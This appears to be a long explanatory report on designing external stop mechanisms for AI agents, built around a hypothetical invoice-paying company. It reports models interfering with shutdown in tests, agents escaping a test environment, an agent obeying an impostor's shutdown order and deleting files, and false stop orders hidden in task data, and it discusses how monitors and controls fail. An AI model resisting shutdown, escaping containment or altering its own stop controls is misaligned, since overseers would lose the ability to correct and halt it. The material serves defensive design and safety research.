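NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. It also claims that its security software for BlueField detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods that install nothing on the monitored machine. Neither speed would make much difference to the invoice company, whose agents make one payment every five seconds. If the policy allows the agents to pay suppliers, a payment on a forged invoice breaks no rule that Sentry could enforce. Operators can add AI models that look for unusual behaviour, but Hardwareluxx considers it an open question how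 reliably the system will recognise problems.

NVIDIA also says that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the policies BlueField enforces. Separate hardware makes tampering harder, but it still runs software, and the NCSC warns that agents may discover vulnerabilities in the technical controls around them. Sentry requires supported hardware, so a company that rents its machines could use it only if the cloud operator had installed it and made it available.

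### The inference service

An agent cannot decide what to do next without its model, so cutting off its access to the model halts it. The provider can refuse the company's requests, or the company can cancel its own API key or block the network route to the provider. Any of these also halts sub-agents that nobody has listed, provided they use the same key or route.

Stopping the model does not cancel decisions it has already returned. One response may contain several payment requests, which the orchestrator will carry out unless something else stops it. A script that the agent wrote earlier also keeps running. Some orchestrators switch to a second provider if the first stops responding, so designers have to make sure that these orchestrators do not treat a deliberate stop as an outage.

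The NCSC advises organisations to separate agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference services where possible. If a deployer runs the model and the agent's tools on one machine, an agent that escapes its sandbox may reach the software that serves the model, and the operator has no network link between the two to cut. Running the model and tools on separate machines lets the operator cut the link and leave the tool side running long enough to save evidence and finish a database change, while the model can continue to serve other agents.

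A company that rents its model already has this separation, and its agents can normally only send text to the inference service. But if its customer chatbot uses the same account with the provider, cancelling the account stops the chatbot as well. If the provider withdraws the model altogether, it stops the systems of thousands of customers.

### The computing hardware

Switching off the machine that runs the orchestrator stops every program on it, including scripts that nobody knew about. It also erases any evidence held only in memory, and a hosting platform may restart the same programs on another machine.

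Cloud companies can already stop a customer without cutting the power, by suspending the account or limiting its use of AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 hardware-level controls from "currently deployable" to "speculative", lists this one as currently deployable. But a customer can avoid it by moving to a cloud company in another jurisdiction, and it doesn't work on customers that own their machines.

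Some researchers want to build the switch into the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes adding thousands of small circuits called security blocks to each AI chip. Each block is a dead man's switch that allows a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, only while it keeps receiving permission. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

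Each block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To increase it, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key, producing a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry and adds a fixed amount to the allowance. Each authorised operation subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

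Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. The large number of blocks is the main defence, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they control.

An attacker who wants to use chips without permission could try to disrupt the licence check with voltage changes or a laser, or to edit the circuits with an ion beam. Stealing the authoriser's secret keys would be far more effective, since the thief could issue unlimited licences. An attacker who wants to shut down chips in legitimate use could do so permanently by destroying every copy of the keys, or temporarily by blocking licence deliveries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also considers an AI system that uses an off switch against other AI systems. Petrie's countermeasures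 include keeping backup keys in several places, requiring several parties to approve a licence, and making licences last for days.

Ansari groups attackers by their resources. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in software and licence checks, and defences against this already exist in some form. Well-funded criminal groups could attack some chips physically. Governments could edit the circuits of one chip but not of thousands one by one, so they would do better to plant a weakness during design or manufacture. Ansari concludes that tampering does not have to be impossible, as long as it costs more than compliance and leaves evidence for inspectors.

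According to the same paper, 40,000 transistors probably leave too little room for defences against voltage attacks and against attackers who extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use. Petrie's main design does not need defences against the second kind of attack because it stores no secret on the chip. Even if the defences doubled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 1% of the H100.

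Nobody has built a working prototype of a hardware off-switch. Ansari rates these switches as requiring research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them, then another 4 years before enough chips have them. The H100 chip already has some of the parts. It can verify its own firmware and prove to an outsider what it is running, but these features do not protect it from physical attack.

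Even a finished version would be of little use against forged invoices. Withholding a licence could take days to have an effect, and it would stop every customer whose work ran on the chip. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks, but the design is mainly a defence against unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips.

### What each control point misses

| Control point | Who holds it | Can the agent reach it? | What else it disrupts | What it misses in the invoice system |
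|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own process | Administrators of the machine | Often, if it can run commands | Almost nothing | Sub-agents, which may keep paying £6,000 a minute |
| Orchestrator | Deployer, or a vendor that hosts it | Sometimes, through its settings | Other agents, if the whole orchestrator stops | Scripts that an agent started as separate programs |
| Tool gateway | Deployer | Not normally, if it runs outside the sandbox | Little, because rules can cover one tool | Direct routes to the bank |
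| Credentials | Deployer and each outside service | Yes, if the agent holds them | Any program that shares them | Up to £360,000 in payments with tokens that nobody can revoke |
| Network connections | Deployer or cloud company | Yes, if the firewall is on a machine it controls | Other programs on the machine, and possibly its logs | Changes to files on the machine |
| Inference service | Provider; the deployer can cut its own access | Rarely, if it is on separate machines | Other software that uses the same account | Payment requests the model has already returned |
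| Computing hardware | Owner of the machines | Not the power supply, but perhaps the cloud account | Everything on the machine | Copies that restart on another machine |

None of the seven reaches the payments already in the bank's queue, which may be worth £90,000. Only the bank can hold those.

### Stopping one agent while the rest run

If only one of the two sub-agents receives forged invoices, a company that can tell them apart can stop that one and leave the other running. The other would still pay about six invoices a minute if the two had been sharing the work equally. A mistaken stop would then interrupt less work, so staff should be more willing to order one early.

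The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and, as CIR Magazine reports, making each action traceable to a particular system or user. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell can update one sandbox's policy while the sandbox is running, and it records each decision to allow or refuse an action. The company could therefore remove one sub-agent's permission to make payments without restarting the other.

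The company can stop a single agent at a control point only if the agent's identity is available there. If both sub-agents use the same key for the model, the provider can't stop one without stopping the other. The bank can hold one sub-agent's payments only if each payment includes a reference showing which sub-agent sent it. The gateway should identify an agent by the sandbox its request came from, because an agent could put another agent's name in the request.

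Stopping only one sub-agent can fail in two ways. The orchestrator may detect the stop and pass the remaining invoices to the other sub-agent, which then pays the forgeries, so the company has to set those invoices aside too. The two sub-agents may also share a weakness. If they use the same model and instructions, an invoice that got past one would probably get past the other. Stopping just one makes sense when the cause seems specific to it, such as a corrupted memory or a stolen credential. If the cause is unknown, it is safer to stop both and restart them one at a time.

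### Copies of the model that others hold

A provider can stop a customer's agent at the inference service by refusing its requests, but only if those requests go to the provider's computers. Anyone with enough hardware and a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run the model without sending the provider any requests, so the provider can't stop it this way.

The provider can withdraw the user's licence, which may make continued use unlawful but does not stop a running program. The provider could also include a kill switch in the software it distributes with the weights, but whoever runs that software can remove the switch. Nobody can recall or patch openly released weights, as Ansari notes, and people can remove or forge the data that shows where a copy came from. The same is true of stolen weights.

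Barnett and Scher ask how far AI would have to spread before an off switch became infeasible. One threshold they suggest is a model so capable that the world could not implement an off switch once copies had spread. If their concern is right, a developer has to consider shutdown before releasing the weights, because afterwards the developer can stop only the copies it runs itself.

Operators can still stop the individual copies they run. Cloud companies could also refuse to run unlicensed models, though they would first have to know which models their customers were running. If the model's provider later discovered a dangerous fault, however, it could do little more than warn the operators.

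### The objection that there is no single switch

Some critics think a kill switch is the wrong idea for software spread over many computers and companies. Mueller, for example, argues that AI computing is no different from any other work shared among many computers, so nobody could govern it without controlling all such networks, which is unrealistic. Ansari treats this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature on controlling AI through hardware.

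Ansari's evidence concerns training. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes, which makes the training harder to detect. Training of this sort may have no central point for a regulator to shut down, but it is unclear whether it can keep up with the largest models.

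For deployed agents, the corresponding proposal is to focus on containment, which means limiting in advance what an agent can reach and do. A limit works even before anyone notices a problem. In the earlier example, an employee ordered a stop 40 minutes after the forged invoices reached the company. A rule that held all payments to new bank accounts for a day could have prevented much of the loss. The NCSC tells organisations to begin by assessing how much autonomy a system needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC with help from the NCSC, suggests considering whether to reduce or eliminate a low-value repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent.

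But containment cannot replace stopping. A useful agent needs some permitted way to affect the outside world, and it can do harm that way. The invoice agents, for example, have to be able to pay suppliers. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found agents that took part in harmful activity during tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open code project. A coding agent might well have permission to contribute to such a project. Containment can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, and someone then has to stop the agents that escaped.

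Containment and kill switches use much of the same equipment. A gateway that limits an agent to certain payments can also block all payments, and a network that limits it to six connections can cut those too. A company with good containment therefore already has most of a kill switch, but it still needs a stop channel, which carries a single stop order to every control point and closes them all.

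Several control points can catch what any one of them misses. A script that the orchestrator does not track still needs the gateway to reach the bank. If the script bypasses the gateway, it lacks a credential, as long as the company never gave the agents the real ones. If it has obtained a token that nobody can revoke, the closed network still blocks it.

Layering control points works only if they do not fail together. Suppose each of three points fails in one stop out of ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one stop out of a thousand. If the three run on the same server under the same administrator account, one fault could disable them all, and they could fail together in close to one stop out of ten. Buying every layer from one supplier creates a milder form of the same risk. Hardwareluxx notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the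 system that monitors them.

The critics are right about AI that has no single operator, such as a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded, or a training run spread across volunteers' computers. The invoice company can put control points around its own agents, but those can't stop somebody else's copy of the model.

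## Why the stop must not depend on the AI's cooperation

An operator can often stop an agent just by sending it a message that tells it to stop. A cooperative agent can then finish its current step and leave its records in order. But this works only if the model responds as its developers intended, and the argument against relying on that has three premises:

1. A system that pursues goals can have a reason to keep running.
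2. Nobody can yet show that training removes this reason.
3. An operator cannot be sure of a control that the system is able to alter.

If these claims are true, something outside the AI has to enforce the stop. Researchers dispute how far the claims about goals and training apply to real systems. The conclusion depends most on the claim about controls, which is ordinary engineering.

### Reasons to keep running

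The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee, and points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the robot picks whatever action makes the coffee most likely to arrive, it will tend to avoid being shut down, even without a survival instinct, because a shutdown would prevent the delivery. Similarly, an invoice agent whose goal is to pay every supplier by the end of the month will fail if someone halts it on the 20th.

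Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, turns this intuition into three theorems. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley uses "prefers" to mean only that the agent acts as if it had a preference.

In the setting for the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose it expects a press with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. If staying on is worth 10 points to it and shutting down is worth 0, then leaving the button alone is worth 5 points, trying to prevent a press 9, and trying to cause one 1. The agent therefore tries to prevent a press. If shutting down were worth 10 points and staying on 0, it would try to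 cause one. Thornley proves that agents that don't assign points behave the same way if their preferences meet certain conditions, one of which is that their preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often care whether it shuts down, which makes it hard to solve the problem by building an indifferent agent. For example, suppose the invoice agent is exactly indifferent between shutting down and paying 100 more invoices. If it is useful, it prefers paying 101 invoices to paying 100, so it also prefers paying 101 to shutting down.

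The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more weight it gives to distant results, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. This is awkward because companies want agents that work towards distant results.

None of this proves that any existing agent resists shutdown. The theorems would not apply to an agent trained to violate one of their conditions. Thornley took a first look at the conditions and found none where a violation would clearly help and clearly leave the agent useful.

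Other philosophers doubt that the case for shutdown resistance is as strong as its supporters believe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both the informal and formal versions of the case need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of human extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that agents with a wide range of goals tend to avoid shutdown. Its objection that the proof concerns shutdown rather than catastrophe doesn't matter here, because shutdown is the subject. A more damaging objection is that what an agent would do under most possible rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it actually has.

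So the premise is true if it means that a system *can* have a reason to keep running, but nobody has shown that a typical one does. Designers of a safety control usually have to plan for what can happen. Thornley also gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. It almost certainly doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't prevent it anyway, so its goals make no difference to whether it shuts down.

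### The off-switch game

An agent can also have a reason to accept a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that tries to do what a human wants without knowing exactly what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide whether to switch the agent off.

Suppose the invoice agent has a batch of payments ready. The batch is worth +10 to the company if the invoices are genuine and −10 if they are forged, and the agent assigns a 0.6 probability to their being genuine. Paying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to an employee who never makes mistakes, the employee allows a genuine batch and stops a forged one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent does best by leaving the switch alone, because the employee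 knows whether the invoices are genuine.

Real employees make mistakes, so suppose this one decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the batch is genuine or forged. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

| Probability that the employee errs | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Deferring |
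| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Deferring |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 1 | 2 | Acting |

The agent prefers to act once *e* exceeds 0.4, which is also the probability that it is wrong if it pays at once. More generally, let *p* be the probability that the batch is genuine, and suppose it is at least 0.5. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The agent therefore defers only to someone it expects to be wrong less often than itself. If it is 99% sure that the invoices are genuine, it defers only if it expects the employee to be right more than 99% of the time.

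Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if an agent is completely certain of what the human wants, even a tiny chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch. They also argue that a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler would be right not to let the toddler turn it off. However, an agent that underestimated an adult employee's judgment would treat the employee the same way.

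The agent's uncertainty is a poor basis for an emergency stop. A good forgery leaves the invoice agent confident but wrong, so it has the least reason to defer when the company most needs to stop it.

Later work generalizes the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) deals with a human and an AI that each see only part of the situation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) acknowledges that the original guarantee can fail if the human and the AI hold different beliefs about the world. Such differences would be common in the invoice company, where the agent may have read an email about a supplier's new bank account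 that the employee has never seen.

The game's main assumption is that the agent is trying to serve the human's interests and treats the human's decision as evidence about them. If developers could verify that, they would already have solved much of the problem.

### Learning from interruptions

Even a well-designed goal can produce bad habits if people interrupt the system while it is learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and whenever it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside to protect it, so it earns nothing. The outdoor job is then worth only about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

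A safely interruptible agent learns to behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong achieve this partly by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings, as though the agent itself had chosen to stop.

Second, they use a learning method that ignores such choices. In Q-learning, a standard method, the robot revises its estimate of an action's value towards

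*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *γ* is a discount for later rewards, and the last term is the value of the best action *a*′ available in the next state *s*′. It doesn't matter whether the robot actually took that best action. A similar method called Sarsa uses the value of the action that the robot did take next. If someone has just forced the robot to stop, the forced stop lowers Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that a simple modification makes Sarsa so too.

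"Safely Interruptible Agents" shows that designers could make even an ideal learner that no real computer could run safely interruptible. This is good evidence against the view that a sufficiently intelligent system must resist shutdown.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite environment in which the robot can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. If people always interrupted the robot at the same place, it might never find out what lies beyond. So a stop order must sometimes have no effect during training, although the probability that it works rises towards 1. The theorem is therefore about what the robot learns, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular stop order will work, which an emergency stop requires.

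It is also unclear how much of this carries over to language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes simple tests for learning agents, notes that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though modifications sometimes help. Developers commonly train language models with such methods. A language model may also pick up ideas about shutdown from its training text, without ever having been interrupted.

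### What tests of current models can establish

In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Perez points out that the scenarios were artificial, that the models often suspected they were being tested, and that nobody knows how common such interference is in ordinary use.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to comply with an order to stop partway through a task, which is a milder problem. Across seven recent models, the rate of non-compliance was between 0.8% and 3.6%, depending on the type of task. The worst model reached 11.7% on one type. In most of the failures on the benchmark tasks, the model simply carried on working.

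The seven models each went through 3,000 tests that used real developers' sessions, and four had no recorded failures. That is a good result, but an emergency stop needs stronger assurance. Even if the tests were independent, a model with no failures in 3,000 of them could still have a true failure rate of about one in 1,000. The tests weren't fully independent, because they reused the same 50 sessions. And if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

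Training may well make most agents stop most of the time, but nobody can yet show that it works in every case that matters. Better methods of inspecting models could one day make that premise false.

### Making obedience the agent's highest goal

A developer might try to make the agent value obedience more than any task. The simplest method, a large bonus for obeying, fails for a reason Benavoli and colleagues explain. Suppose the invoice agent values each payment at 1 and obeying a stop order at 1,000. If it expects to make more than 1,000 further payments, it does better by disobeying. At 12 payments a minute, it could make that many in less than an hour and a half. A larger bonus only raises the threshold. An infinite bonus makes the agent useless, because infinity plus one payment is no better than infinity plus none, so the agent can no longer tell good work from bad.

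Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ranking. The agent first compares two options by whether they follow the operator's current instruction to stop or keep running, and considers the value of the tasks only if the options tie. An option that obeys and pays no invoices therefore ranks above one that disobeys and pays a million. If the instruction is to keep running, the same ranking discourages the agent from shutting itself down.

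Their main assumption is that the surrounding infrastructure can bring everything to a safe state once the agent obeys, as a qualified pilot can when an autopilot switches off. They also leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system. An agent might not learn it from examples of human choices. If most of the examples showed people preferring a shutdown but didn't record whether they had ordered one, the agent could learn to always seek shutdown.

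Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers making shutdown the agent's main goal. Developers would put the AI in a fairly weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, with an off switch between the two, and tell it to do useful work only if it can't reach the switch. An AI too weak to break out of the inner sandbox would do the work, while one capable enough to be dangerous would break out and switch itself off. For instance, the switch could be a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, so an AI that gained unrestricted internet access could achieve its goal at once.

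Conitzer lists four requirements for this. Every dangerous capability must come with an easier way to reach the switch, and developers must test a moderately capable AI before they build a dangerous one. The AI must use the switch as soon as it can. Finally, developers must stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down. The last requirement is the hardest to rely on, because developers under commercial pressure could instead strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

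Even if all of this worked, it would not help the invoice company much. Conitzer's switch responds to an AI's capability, and an agent doesn't need to be very capable to pay forged invoices.

### Controls that the agent can alter

Suppose the invoice company's stop setting is in a file that the agent can edit. The agent may never change it, but to be sure of that, the company would have to predict everything the agent will do, including when it misbehaves, which is when the setting is needed.

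An ordinary accident or attack could also lead the agent to disable the stop, even if it has no reason to keep running. It might delete the file while clearing disk space, or a forged invoice might contain hidden instructions to change the setting. So even if the sceptics are entirely right about the goals of AI systems, the company should put the stop where the agent can't alter it. The case for an external stop is therefore stronger than the case that AI systems resist shutdown.

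Even an agent that is willing to stop can fail to do so. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of the shutdown problem, separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and counts the system as shut down only when its sub-agents have stopped too. The main invoice agent could agree to stop, report that it had stopped, and leave two sub-agents paying £6,000 a minute.

External controls can also fail, as OpenAI's test environment did, and this is the main objection to relying on them. But an agent that can edit its own stop setting has no barrier to get past at all. A tool gateway is also much easier to test than a model. If its rule is to reject every payment request, engineers can check that it does so, whatever the model writes in the request. The aim is to bring the invoice agent as close as possible to the position of MuZero, whose goals don't affect whether it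 shuts down.

External control through a gateway also leaves the model unchanged. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, methods that train an agent to accept shutdown impose a "safety tax" because they make it perform worse. A gateway costs money to build and adds a small delay to each request, but the company needs one anyway to limit what its agents can do.

Cooperation can still help, so the company can also send its agents a message to stop, as long as the gateway doesn't wait for a reply.

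### Stop orders from impostors

An agent can also be too willing to stop. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than an agent's owner asked the agent to carry out privileged operations on the chat service Discord. The agent refused, saying that only its owner could request them. The person then changed their display name to match the owner's, contacted the agent in a different channel and ordered it to shut down. The agent accepted the order. *Agents of Chaos* reports that it also deleted files and reassigned administrator access, although one caption describes it only as beginning to prepare the shutdown.

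The researchers suggest giving the agent the owner's permanent user ID, which another user can't copy as easily as a name. That would help, but the model would still check the ID itself, and the right text might cause it to make an exception.

Training a model to obey stop orders more readily can make this problem worse. Biyani and colleagues hid false stop orders in files and data that models read during their tasks, at a stage when the models had no way to check an order's source. Of the 32 false orders, one model stopped for 26, another for 15, a third for one, and a fourth for none. The models that complied best with genuine orders tended to be the easiest to stop with false ones. The exact rates are uncertain with only 32 attempts per model, but the pattern makes sense because a model that can't tell genuine orders from false ones can't become more obedient to the first kind without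 also obeying more of the second.

The researchers then gave the models a tool for checking whether an order carried the operator's digital signature. The models failed to comply with genuine orders less often in 12 of 14 comparisons, though the two sets of tests also differed in other ways. Some models checked the signature, learned that the order was genuine, and still carried on. In the tests with developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after a successful check.

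These results suggest that the model shouldn't decide whether an order is genuine. Conventional software can reliably check an order's signature and then enforce the order regardless of the model's output.

For the invoice company, a false order would cause a wrongful stop, meaning a stop when the system was not misbehaving. The immediate harm might be only late payments. But an attacker who could send false orders repeatedly could keep the company from paying anyone, or cause so many stops that its staff learned to ignore them.

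### What the stop channel needs

If the stop channel depends on the agent, or on anything the agent controls, then the stop does too, because even an excellent gateway can't carry out an order that never reaches it.

**The agent must not be able to change the stop setting**, the gateway's rules or the software that reads them. Indirect permissions are easier to miss than direct ones. For example, if the company uses a coding agent to maintain the gateway, that agent can change the stop even though the invoice agents can't. A person should approve any change it proposes to that code, and the company should test the change before installing it.

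In the 2017 Triton malware attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, the safety controllers were separate from the equipment that ran the process, but the attackers could still reach them over the network from an engineer's workstation. Each controller had a physical key switch that determined whether it would accept new programming, and staff had left the switch in the position that allowed changes. An AI system's stop controls need a similar switch, kept locked during normal operation, so that software on the agent's network cannot rewrite them.

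The agents must not have, or be able to get, the credentials that control the stop. Separate passwords may not be enough. For example, an invoice agent might be able to read the company's email to collect invoices. If the stop service resets forgotten passwords by email, the agent could reset the password and log in, and so could someone who steals the agent's credentials. The stop credentials should therefore have a recovery process that doesn't go through any account an agent can read.

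**Authenticated orders.** In their paper on safe interruptibility, Orseau and Armstrong suggest that an agent might respond only to a digitally signed message. In the invoice system, the employee's device would use a secret key to sign an order that names the agents, the kind of stop, the time and a serial number. The gateway and the orchestrator would each hold the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. They would reject an order if someone had altered it or if they had already received one with the same serial number. Orders to restart need the same protection, since an attacker could undo a stop by replaying an old one.

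Authentication makes a stop a little harder to order. Anyone can press the emergency button on a machine without proving who they are, but in the invoice system, an employee who spends five minutes looking for a security key lets another £30,000 go out. Keeping the key ready and making the check fast reduces this delay. A gateway that stores the public key can check a signature in a fraction of a second without contacting a login service, which might be unavailable.

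A signature can't help if the stop order never arrives. To guard against this, the gateway can use a dead man's switch, which closes it unless it receives a signed message every five minutes permitting payments to continue. If the stop channel failed, at most £30,000 would go out before the gateway closed. The drawback, as with any gateway that fails closed, is that a harmless network fault would also halt payments.

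The shutdown channel should run on separate infrastructure so that it keeps working when the systems around it fail. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected the data centres of Facebook, now Meta, from the rest of its network, and its services went offline for about six hours. Engineers couldn't use their normal remote access because it depended on the failed network, and the backup network was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools needed the company's internet address system, which had also failed. The company had to send engineers to the data centres in person.

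No attacker was involved, and nobody was trying to stop an AI, but the incident shows that a recovery tool can depend on the thing it is supposed to recover without anyone noticing until both fail. The invoice company should therefore list everything its stop order needs, such as the network, the login system, the address system and the office chat program staff might use to raise the alarm. If the agents run in one cloud account, the stop service should run in another, with a different administrator login and its own connection to the gateway.

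The company also needs a way to reach the bank during an outage. If it stores the telephone number and the agreed procedure for a hold only on its network, an employee may be unable to look them up. A printed copy of both would be enough.

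## When a stop should fire and how fast it takes effect

Even a gateway that the agents can't alter lets them pay until a person or a rule orders it to close. A trigger is the evidence or measured condition that justifies such an order. Designers have to choose triggers before launch, because many depend on data that the system records only if engineers set it up to. They also have to weigh the risk of stopping late against the risk of stopping wrongly. In the invoice system, each minute of delay can cost up to £6,000, while a wrongful stop leaves genuine suppliers unpaid.

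### Manual and automatic triggers

A manual trigger depends on a person who notices something wrong, understands it and acts. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The hazard was in plain view, and anyone was allowed to press the button. A forged invoice is much harder to spot. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

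People and automatic triggers each miss some problems. Automatic triggers are faster and don't get distracted, but people are better at cases that nobody wrote a rule for. If a supplier phones to ask why its payment went to an unfamiliar account, the employee who takes the call learns something that no counter in the gateway records.

| Automatic trigger | Example in the invoice system | What it misses | What sets it off wrongly |
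|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | More than £10,000 an hour to accounts the company has never paid before | A forger who stays just under the limit | A month with many new suppliers |
| Error rate | The bank rejects more than 5% of payments | Forged payments that go through normally | A fault at the bank |
| Forbidden action | An agent tries to change a supplier's bank details | Harm done through permitted actions | A badly written rule |
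| Unusual access | An agent opens the payroll records | An attacker who copies the agent's normal pattern | A new but legitimate task |
| Drift over many steps | An agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary outside the company | Sequences that the designers didn't foresee | Legitimate tasks that need the same steps |

A forbidden action is the clearest trigger, because one attempt is enough to justify a stop and the gateway can refuse it immediately. A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody works out what went wrong. If every payment were forged and went to a new account, the agents would reach the £10,000 limit after 20 payments, or 100 seconds. Error rates catch broken software well but fraud poorly, because a competent forgery produces no errors.

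Some events justify a stop before anything has gone wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists reasons to revoke an agent's access, including a leaked credential, a corrupted memory, and a change to the model or its instructions. A change of model justifies a stop even if the new model may work well, because the company tested only the old one.

A model's refusal does not by itself stop a task. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that several models refused a malicious task in words but later began to inspect files or change things. The orchestrator, the software running the models, hadn't treated the refusal as final, so the cycle of requests continued. A designer can fix this by having the orchestrator end the task when the model refuses it.

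### Thresholds fixed in advance

After the crash of October 1987, US stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. In March 2020, the 7% threshold triggered halts on four days. Because the halts were automatic, nobody had to decide during a panic whether the fall was justified.

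The invoice company can copy much of this. The exchanges use a number that everyone can check, and they chose the percentages in advance, so a trader who is losing money can't argue for a little more time. The early halts are short, so a false alarm does little harm.

Fixed thresholds also affect how people behave as a stop gets close. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the market breached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule after its fourth day. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the halt could trap them. The two thresholds were also close together, which left prices little room to settle after the first halt.

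The company using the invoice agents might hold payments to new accounts for review when they exceed £10,000 an hour, and stop all payments when those to new accounts exceed £30,000 an hour. A forger who knew the first limit could submit invoices for £9,900 an hour indefinitely, so the company would keep the figures confidential and cap the weekly total below what the hourly limit would allow.

### Drift over harmless-looking steps

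Except for drift, the triggers in the table check a single action or a running total, so they can miss a data leak made up of ordinary steps. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict such leaks and other violations before the last step.

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet about nine times on each of 40 simulated office tasks, ten in each of four categories, which gave 357 traces, or records of complete runs. After every step, they noted the most sensitive data the agent had seen so far, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. They then used twelve rules to convert these notes into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

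From 285 of the traces, they counted how often an agent at each level moved to another level on its next step. An agent at the critical level, for example, stayed there 93% of the time and reached a violation 7% of the time. If the next step depends only on the current level, which is the defining assumption of a Markov chain, the agent's chance of a violation within five steps is

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30.

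An agent at a lower level can reach a violation by several routes, so the general method puts all the one-step probabilities in a matrix, **P**, and raises it to the power *h* to get the probabilities after *h* steps. The monitor uses a separate matrix for each category of task and raises an alarm when the probability of a violation exceeds a set threshold.

On the remaining 72 traces, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 that contained a violation (94.7%, 95% confidence interval 83% to 99%). It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe traces (11.8%, interval 5% to 27%). On average, the alarm came 3.7 steps before the violation. When a second model, Claude Haiku, judged each step separately, it caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe traces.

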